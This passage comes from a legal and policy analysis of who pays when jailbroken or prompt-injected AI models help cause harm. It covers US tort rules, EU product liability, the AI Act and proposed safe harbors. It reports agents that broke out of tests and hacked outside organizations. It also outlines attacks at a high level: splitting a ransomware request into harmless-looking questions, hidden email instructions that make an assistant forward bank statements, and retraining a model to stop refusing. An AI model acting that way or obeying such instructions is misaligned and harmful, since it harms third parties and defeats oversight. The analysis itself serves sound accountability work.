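Outside evaluators are more likely to notice this, especially if they can read internal records and talk to staff. But a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep evaluators out, since a victim might obtain their reports. To offset that incentive, Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for a developer that had not hired credible independent investigators, and personal liability for its directors after a catastrophe. He doubts that even these measures would be enough without mandatory outside checks.

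Lawmakers could also limit what victims may use as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already prevents a victim from using a later repair to prove that a defendant was careless or that its product was defective, since a company might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger after an accident. The victim can still use the repair to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, and many courts do not extend it to internal reports about what went wrong. State rules vary. California's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability.

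Congress has gone further in some industries. Victims of a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, and a 2005 law protects many of the safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organizations. Similar protection for AI test results would encourage developers to look for problems and share what they found. But victims of a jailbreak depend heavily on the developer's records, so blanket secrecy would keep many of them from proving valid claims. A narrower rule could protect reports that a developer sends to a regulator or to other developers, while still letting courts see its conversation logs and decisions about fixes.

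Product law also imposes duties after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a seller that later discovers a danger must warn people if the risk is substantial, it can identify and reach them, and the danger justifies the burden of warning them. It generally doesn't have to recall the product unless the government orders a recall or it has chosen to conduct one. The recall rule makes little sense for a hosted model, which nobody has to return. It suits open-weight models better, because their developers may only be able to offer a warning.

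### A jailbreak reported on day 0

Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak of a hosted coding assistant on day 0. The jailbreak gets the model to write ransomware by splitting the request into several harmless-looking questions. The developer partly fixes the problem on day 20, and on day 40 a criminal uses a variation of the method to attack a clinic.

On day 0 the developer has a duty to read the report promptly, but it does not yet have to fix the jailbreak. It should reproduce the jailbreak, judge how much it would help a criminal, and search recent conversations for signs that anyone is already using it. If the clinic had been attacked on day 1, the report would have added little to its case against the developer, because even a careful company needs more than a day to fix a jailbreak. If a jailbreak is dangerous enough, however, the developer should immediately block a whole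 category of requests, or suspend the model, while it works on a better fix.

How long a developer may reasonably take to fix a jailbreak depends on the danger. Twenty days seems defensible for ransomware if the company was working on the problem throughout, since Anthropic took a similar time over the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. It would be hard to defend if the report had sat unread for 18 of those days. If the company decides that a jailbreak is too harmless to fix, it should write down why, because a jury is more likely to believe a reason recorded at the time than one that lawyers supply later.

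On day 20 the developer knows that its fix is incomplete, so it has obligations beyond the fix. It should tell the researcher, who may otherwise publish believing the problem is gone. It should also warn deployers whose versions may remain vulnerable, and other developers if the method works on their models. Most importantly, it should watch for people trying variations of the jailbreak.

If the fix blocks 90 percent of variations and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a criminal who tries ten has about a 65 percent chance of getting through. If the developer suspends any account after three blocked attempts, the criminal's chance falls to 27 percent, unless he opens another account. The suspension rule would therefore stop about 58 percent of the attackers who would otherwise succeed, just enough for the clinic to show that the missing rule probably caused its loss.

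By day 40, the strength of the developer's defense may depend on how many attempts the criminal needed. If the log shows that he succeeded on his second, suspension after three failures would have made no difference, and the clinic would have to identify another precaution. If he succeeded on his eighth, after seven failures that nobody reviewed, the clinic has a strong case for negligence. Punitive damages would still be unlikely, because a company that fixed most of the problem in 20 days was not indifferent to it. They would be much more likely if the company had ignored the report, or had banned the researcher and left the jailbreak working.

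The clinic could use the fix from day 20 as evidence because the developer made it before the attack. If the developer added the suspension rule on day 45, Rule 407 would stop the clinic from using the new rule to prove carelessness in federal court. But if the developer told the jury that such a rule had not been feasible, the clinic could point out that the developer had introduced it within five days.

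## European law on defective and insecure software

BabidiGhost mostly attacked organizations in Belgium, France and Switzerland, so many of his victims would sue in Europe rather than the United States. Belgian and French victims of later attacks may be able to use the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and requires EU member states to make manufacturers liable under national law for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers took reasonable care.

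The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products launched "after 9 December", which would have left those launched that day under neither the new directive nor the old one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake in May. A model released earlier generally stays under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring it under the new one. The change normally has to increase the danger, or alter its nature, in a way not foreseen in the developer's first risk assessment. Letting an old chatbot control its users' computers might qualify, but adding a stronger filter would not.

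### Software as a product

The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or on the maker's servers. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product in Europe, but American courts have not yet settled the question.

If a startup builds a service on a defective model, an injured person can claim the full loss from either the startup or the model's developer. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue the company that imported the product or the developer's authorized representative in the EU. These rules would help someone injured through a Chinese model, unless the attacker had downloaded it from a foreign website.

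A developer could still argue that a harmful answer is information, which the Directive does not count as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. This argument might protect the developer of a chatbot that only explains how to disable medical equipment, but it would be unlikely to protect the developer of an agent that disables the equipment itself.

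### What the victim has to prove

The victim must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The reference to the public at large helps victims of jailbreaks, who are usually not customers.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it meets "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". They also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays under the developer's control, so the developer can't defend today's safeguards by arguing that they were adequate at launch. A competitor's better filter does not prove a defect on its own, but it would help the victim show how much safety was achievable.

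Much of the evidence will be on the developer's servers. Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the request is necessary and proportionate. It can also restrict who sees trade secrets. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the victim has to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The developer can try to rebut any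 of these presumptions.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, there is a 60 percent chance that the model's help made the difference to an attack. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact before they accept it, and 60 percent might not convince them. Under the presumption for complex cases, 60 percent should be enough, though a one-in-three chance probably would not be.

### When a criminal exploits the defect

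Article 13 of the Directive is the most important rule for jailbreaks. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the third party's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Recital 55, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, gives the example of someone "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product". So if a criminal and a defective model together cause €10 million of covered damage and the criminal has no money, the developer pays all €10 million. In much of the United States, the developer could try to blame the criminal for most or all of the loss.

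The 1985 directive already had this rule about third parties. The important changes are that software is now clearly a product and that the preamble mentions hacking.

A victim must first establish that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the damage, so Article 13 doesn't make a developer liable for every crime its model assists. The rule also doesn't cover a victim's own fault. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot and then harms himself with its help, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation.

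### Losses and defenses

The Directive's biggest limit is the kind of damage it covers. Only natural persons can be injured parties, so companies cannot claim for their own losses. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies after an attack on a hospital | Yes |
| A person develops a medically recognized psychological illness | Yes |
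| An attack ruins a laptop that its owner uses for work and at home | Yes |
| An attack deletes family photographs | Yes, but there may be no financial loss if the owner has a backup |
| An attack deletes a person's files, some of which she uses for work | Not the work files |
| An attack ruins a hospital's own equipment | No |
| A thief copies personal records | Not by itself |
| A thief empties a bank account | No |

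A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. This state-of-the-art defense will seldom work for jailbreaks, because developers know that people can jailbreak their models. A developer might say that nobody could have discovered one particular method, but the victim would reply that the defect was the weak safeguard, not the method. The defense also doesn't cover a defect that was discoverable but impossible to repair, so a developer with a known weakness that nobody can fix would have to argue instead that the public isn't entitled to expect better.

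The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model online for free would probably be exempt, but a company that releases an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services probably would not, because supplying a free product can still be commercial. A company that builds someone else's exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

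Open-weight developers may face a further risk because many of their licenses expressly allow users to modify the model. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, for example when someone retrained the model to stop refusing. It can't use this defense if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes it authorizes others to make. A literal reading could therefore make a developer liable for a criminal's retraining. A court might well reject this reading, especially if the license prohibited illegal uses, since permission to adapt a model hardly extends to turning it into a hacking tool.

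### The insurer and the hospital patient

Even if the attack had happened a month later and involved a new model, the insurer could not use the new Directive against the developer, because it is a company and it lost money and control of its data. Its policyholders are natural persons, but the intruder copied their records without destroying them, so a policyholder could claim only if she suffered further harm, such as a recognized psychological illness.

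She would probably do better to sue the insurer under European data protection law, which the Directive leaves intact. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court held that fear of misuse can count as damage and that the hackers' crime did not automatically excuse the agency. The insurer might therefore have to compensate its policyholders and be unable to recover the money from the developer under product liability law.

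The result could be different if a jailbroken agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died. The law covers death as a form of damage, and the attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability for a defect. The parties would mainly dispute whether the model was defective because it could be jailbroken, and in particular whether a jailbreak exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability or is only a use the developer didn't want.

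The developer would argue that cybersecurity means protecting a system and the people who rely on it, and that nobody attacked its system, because the customer persuaded the model to write an attack on someone else's. It could also cite recital 46, which limits reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That passage explains the presumption for obvious malfunctions, so the family probably couldn't use that presumption. The developer would want the court to apply the same limit when deciding whether the model was defective.

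The family could answer that a filter is a security barrier and that the attacker broke through it. Recital 115 of the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, offers some support by listing "circumvention of safety measures" among the matters that cybersecurity protection for the most powerful models should consider. The family's reading also fits the Directive's preamble, where the test is whether a vulnerability makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, regardless of whether it endangers the product's user.

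The family seems to have the better argument when the attacker defeated a real safeguard. But the case shouldn't depend on whether the flaw is called a vulnerability. If only a broken filter counted as one, a developer could improve its legal position by installing no filter. The general test avoids this result, because the public can be entitled to expect a safeguard that the developer never built.

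### The forwarded bank statements

The woman whose email assistant followed a stranger's hidden instructions would find it much easier to prove a defect. She was using the assistant lawfully and for its intended purpose, and an outsider attacked her through a weakness in it, which is a cybersecurity vulnerability in the ordinary sense. She could also argue that sending bank statements to a stranger was an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume the defect.

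She could sue the company that sold the assistant under its own brand, and the terms she accepted would not limit her claim. She could also sue the developer of the underlying model if the model was defective. The developer might avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design, for instance because the seller let it send documents without asking for approval.

But she would probably recover nothing for the theft. The stranger invaded her privacy and may have emptied her bank account, but the Directive doesn't cover either kind of loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies that sell AI agents will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

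If the hidden instructions had made the assistant delete her family photographs instead, she could claim the cost of recovering them. The Directive therefore gives her a remedy for the attack that many people would consider less serious. Small claims will at least be easier than before, because the new rules drop a €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Progress in the member states

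Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. The first adopted its law around the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Jones Day reported that by June, governments including those of Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania had published draft bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no publicly known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain over the summer. France had set up a working group.

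In Germany, new rules covering apps, software and AI systems take effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November, but Januschewsky wrote five days before the deadline that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The delays matter because a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, as the EU's highest court confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim may sometimes sue the state for the delay. Neither would help her as much as a clear national law.

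States aren't supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient, but the Directive leaves them some choices, such as keeping existing laws that deny manufacturers the state-of-the-art defense. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft laws already differed on this defense, compensation for non-financial harm and how much evidence companies must disclose. Victims who can sue in more than one country may therefore choose between them based on these differences.

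### The Cyber Resilience Act

Judges can look at the duties regulators enforce to decide how much safety the public can expect from software. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of connected devices and software to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Most of the other duties follow on 11 December 2027. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a critic who calls them "extremely heavy", partly because manufacturers must supply free security updates for at least five years.

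A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In the earlier example of a jailbreak reported on day 0 and used against a clinic on day 40, the researcher's report alone would not trigger these deadlines. If the developer learned of the attack on day 40 and had a better fix on day 60, it would owe the early warning by day 41 and the final report by day 74.

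These deadlines apply only if the jailbreak is a vulnerability in a product the law covers. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It covers apps and the remote computing they depend on, but may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The duty to report also applies only if an attacker has exploited the weakness in a system without its owner's permission. A prompt injection against the woman's assistant fits that description well, but a jailbreak fits less well because the criminal is using an account the developer gave him, though he has no permission to defeat its filters.

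If a developer leaves a known vulnerability unrepaired, a victim could cite the failure as evidence of a defect, though missing a reporting deadline does not necessarily make a product defective. A manufacturer may also be liable for damage that results from its failure to supply a necessary update it could have supplied, even though the Product Liability Directive does not itself require security updates.

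### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies more directly to jailbreaks. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes trying to jailbreak them. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

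Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to jailbreak or retrain the model. The chapter treats these safeguards as a safety matter and covers security against theft and unauthorized access separately. This separation supports a developer's argument that a jailbreak is not a cybersecurity problem, although the AI Act's preamble suggests that it is. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. A court could also use it as evidence of the precautions that serious developers take.

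A victim would gain more if she could show that the developer had broken Article 55 itself, because a court might then presume a defect. She would have to persuade the court that the article is a product safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of damage. A family could argue this after an attack on several hospitals, but it would be harder to argue after the theft of one laptop, because the article concerns risks on a much larger scale. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, must keep the documents it obtains confidential, so the victim would usually need a court order against the developer to get evidence of a breach.

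The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July expanded the office's role but postponed the duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028.

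The first enforcement effort is about agents that broke out of tests, rather than about jailbreaks. In October the office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring matters for jailbreaks too. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. That objection would be much weaker for a jailbreak of a model already on the market.

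### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have applied to claims based on fault, such as carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Both companies and individuals could have used it to claim for any kind of damage that national law recognized.

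The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because, according to its work program for that year, it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a new law that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

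The Product Liability Directive already covers injuries from defective products such as exploding chargers, and will cover injuries from defective software in the same way. The AI Act lets regulators fine developers, but these fines do not compensate victims.

The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive might have helped a victim like the insurer. The insurer can still sue the developer for carelessness under national law, but without special help in proving its case. In France, it could in principle recover purely financial losses caused by another company's fault. German law usually does not allow this, and the directive would not have changed that.

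## Safe harbors for developers who meet a standard

Several American proposals would create a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a developer from liability if it meets stated safety conditions, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an outside audit. The protection can range from relief from punitive damages to complete immunity. The withdrawn European proposal would instead have made it easier to sue a careless developer.

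### One fraud claim under four kinds of protection

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a swindler jailbreaks a hosted chatbot, uses it to impersonate a widow's bank, and takes $300,000 from her. An auditor had found that the developer's safeguards met the required standard, but the developer had left a researcher's report of this jailbreak unanswered for two months. The court allows a claim for purely financial loss, which many courts would not. The widow has a 50 percent chance of proving her case, and a 10 percent chance of also proving recklessness and winning another $600,000 in punitive damages.

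| Protection for the developer | Most she could receive | Average value of her claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | $210,000 |
| A presumption that it took reasonable care | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| No punitive damages | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| A cap of $100,000 on all damages | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing |

The second row assumes that the presumption reduces her chance of proving carelessness to 40 percent. The real effect could be smaller, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. A presumption would matter more where the law now helps the claimant. In California, for example, the company may have to prove that its design's benefits outweigh its risks.

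A low cap on damages can work almost like immunity. A lawyer who takes a third of any award would expect about $17,000 from the capped claim, which might not pay for one expert witness. A $10 million cap would make no difference to the widow.

### Safe harbors for data breaches and software

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the usual American model. It gives a company a complete defense to tort claims that poor security caused a breach of personal data. The company must prove that it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from NIST, and that it followed the program. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The law is still in force, though courts seem to have decided few if any reported cases based on it.

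The defense protects the company that held the data, so an Ohio insurer in the position of BabidiGhost's victim could try to use it if its policyholders sued. The insurer would have trouble showing that it followed a recognized framework, because it had left a well-known flaw unpatched. The developer of the model that the intruder used could not rely on the law.

Connecticut adopted a weaker safe harbor in 2021. It protects a company that follows a recognized framework only from punitive damages, and not if the company was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Since courts seldom award punitive damages for anything less, the law gives companies very little protection.

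In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration promised an "adaptable safe harbor framework" for companies that develop and maintain software securely. The framework would have drawn on NIST's secure development practices and changed as those practices improved. The same plan, since abandoned, would have made vendors easier to sue, giving them a reason to qualify for the safe harbor.

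### Proposals to protect AI developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its model's errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used the model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, tell professionals about the model's limits, and keep this information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. The bill would not affect the widow's claim, because a swindler is not a licensed professional serving a client.

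Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from much larger claims. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would qualify if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

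The bill would produce strange results. Suppose a careless developer's model helps someone release a poison, and courts value each death at $5 million. The developer could owe $495 million if 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, but would owe nothing if 100 die. The bill would not affect the widow's claim, which is far too small.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, saying its approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll question apparently did not mention that developers would have to do anything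 in return, which probably explains part of the opposition. In March the Illinois Senate gave its committee until 24 April to act on the bill. In July the state enacted a different AI safety law, which does not include this immunity.

California's SB 813 lost its safe harbor before it became law. An earlier version would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if a private organization had certified its model, according to BillTrack50. Under the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, developers may choose to have a state-approved organization assess their models. If someone later sues the developer, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A jury could therefore weigh the audit against other evidence, such as a report that the developer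 never answered. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has another year to write its criteria for approving assessors.

The idea behind the earlier version is close to that of Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposed that governments license several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would have to meet a higher standard of care, which might include robustness against jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests. In exchange, it would be protected from tort liability when its users misuse its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), names as the bill's source.

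Ball's plan would block the widow's claim more than the others would, because fraud by users is one of the harms it is meant to address. She could succeed only through an exception for recklessness or gross negligence, and two months of silence might not qualify. No legislature has adopted the plan. Ball later wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that existing liability law would probably serve well for the next few years, though it might need major changes in the long run.

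The White House went further in March 2026 and recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* reports. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, takes this to mean that states should not hold developers liable for such conduct. The law firm Alston & Bird says it is unclear how far the recommendation would override state law. If "penalizing" includes awarding damages, the widow would lose no matter how careless the developer had been. The recommendation doesn't require developers to meet any standard, so it would give them immunity rather than a safe harbor.

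### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over state law

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require outside evaluators to assess frontier models and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent danger. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

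By Anthropic's account, the draft is not a safe harbor from damages. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The widow could therefore still sue for negligence. The draft might limit other remedies, however. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state that wanted such an order, as Florida does against OpenAI, would have to base its request on a different danger.

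Critics objected mainly to replacing state laws with a federal rule that only Congress could strengthen. Hashim points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the rival FRONTIER Act in July. It would also override some state laws, but it would let a federal official issue and update the rules. An earlier draft of that bill limited the override to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

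Cimino answered that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. He admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough", and said that Anthropic would clarify that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Uniform rules would spare developers from following 50 sets of requirements. But states have so far been quicker than Congress to pass AI safety laws, so overriding them would do harm if the federal rule turned out to be weak.

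### Published safety plans without immunity

The main state laws that the draft would override do not limit liability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July, uses the same template and adds annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028.

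Only the state attorney general can seek penalties when a developer violates its plan, but a victim may be able to use the violation as evidence of negligence in her own suit. If a developer had promised to investigate every reported jailbreak within five days, failing to respond to a report for two months would look worse than if it had made no promise.

This strategy has limits. The plans deal with disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, so they may contain no promise about fraud. Courts also don't treat every broken company rule as negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman was hurt when another audience member fell on her while returning to his seat in the dark. She argued that ushers had broken the opera house's own rule about escorting latecomers with a flashlight. New York's highest court ruled against her because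 a company is not negligent just for breaking a rule of its own that demands more than reasonable care.

Without that limit, a developer would have a strong reason to promise as little as possible. Even with the limit, it has some reason to write vaguely, since nobody can prove that it broke a promise to "take reports seriously". The law firm Akerman adds that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether developers follow their plans.

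### Certainty, incentives and insurance

A developer now has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable years later. Under a safe harbor, it can know in advance what it must do, and a small company can decide whether it can afford to enter the market. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that doing nothing is the riskiest choice for developers, because judges could apply strict liability to AI without any legislature voting for it.

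A safe harbor can also give a developer a reason to improve its safeguards. Suppose the chatbot's developer expects 20 claims a year like the widow's, costing an average of $4.2 million in total. Meeting the standard would cost it another $2 million a year. Full immunity would save it $4.2 million and the $100,000 cap would save it $3.2 million, so either would be worth the expense. Protection from punitive damages would save only $1.2 million, and the presumption only $600,000. The forms that leave victims with most of their rights may therefore attract few developers, unless the standard is cheap to meet.

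The incentive also depends on courts holding developers liable. If judges dismissed nine in ten of these claims, even full immunity would be worth only $420,000. No court has yet held a developer liable to a stranger for a crime committed with a jailbroken model, so a safe harbor might offer too little today to change developers' behavior.

Ball gives a different reason to use standards for the largest disasters. He thinks liability does little to prevent them because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of investing to avoid them. If so, a required safeguard could prevent more harm than the threat of a lawsuit. This argument would support a bill like SB 3444 if its standard were demanding, but developers can meet it mainly by publishing documents.

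Supporters also expect safe harbors to make AI risks easier to insure. With a cap, an insurer knows the most it could have to pay on a claim, and an audit gives it some evidence about how well a developer is protected. But *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) describes insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement for it. A developer with full immunity has no reason to buy liability insurance, so the insurance argument supports a cap better than it supports immunity.

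### Old checklists, minimum effort and unpaid victims

A list of required safeguards can quickly become outdated. Ohio's law gives companies a year to comply after one of its listed frameworks is revised. That may be reasonable for ordinary data security, but a jailbreak can spread within hours. A developer could follow every item on last year's list, and a teenager could still defeat all of its filters by pasting in a prompt.

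Developers may also do only the minimum the standard requires. In Ramakrishnan's example of three safety programs, if the advanced program were enough for immunity, the developer would have no legal reason to buy the comprehensive one, even though the additional harm it prevented would far exceed its extra cost. Full immunity would also stop judges from finding a whole industry's practice too weak, as Learned Hand did in the tugboat case.

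A fraud victim would receive nothing under full immunity, even if the developer had ignored a warning. When Congress limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986, it set up a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Lawmakers could likewise charge protected developers a levy to pay victims of misuse. But the fund's administrators would have to decide which frauds involved a jailbroken model, which is often hard to establish.

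Companies can also shape the standard that protects them. New York lawmakers removed audits from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Developers know more about safeguards than legislators do, so a standard written without their input might be useless. But industry influence is more dangerous when a weak standard brings immunity than when it only determines what a company must publish.

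Private certifiers create another opening for industry influence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The competing certifiers in Ball's proposal would face the same pressure, although the government could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

An experiment in India suggests that the pressure is real and that better rules can reduce it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, who were normally chosen and paid by the factories they audited. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and checked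 some of their work. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

Both SB 813 and Anthropic's draft let developers pay their assessors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition is probably not enough to keep assessors impartial, because a developer that dislikes one result can hire a different assessor next time.

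### Expert hours as a standard

Lawmakers could require a result instead of listing safeguards. For example, a developer might qualify only if outside experts failed to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours of work. The UK's AI Security Institute already measures how long its experts need to find one. Developers could choose any method that worked. The standard would become harder to meet as the experts learned new attacks, which would largely keep it from becoming outdated, provided they tested again every few months.

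A single test would be easy to pass by luck. Suppose experts need an average of 20 hours to jailbreak a weak model and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. About 14 percent of teams would still fail within 40 hours. If the developer hired five teams and reported only the best result, the weak model would pass about 52 percent of the time.

Regulators could instead count the total number of jailbreaks the five teams find in their combined 200 hours, and pass a model with no more than four. The weak model would then pass only about 3 percent of the time, while a model that takes 200 hours to break on average would pass more than 99 percent of the time. At $200 an hour, the experts' time would cost $40,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

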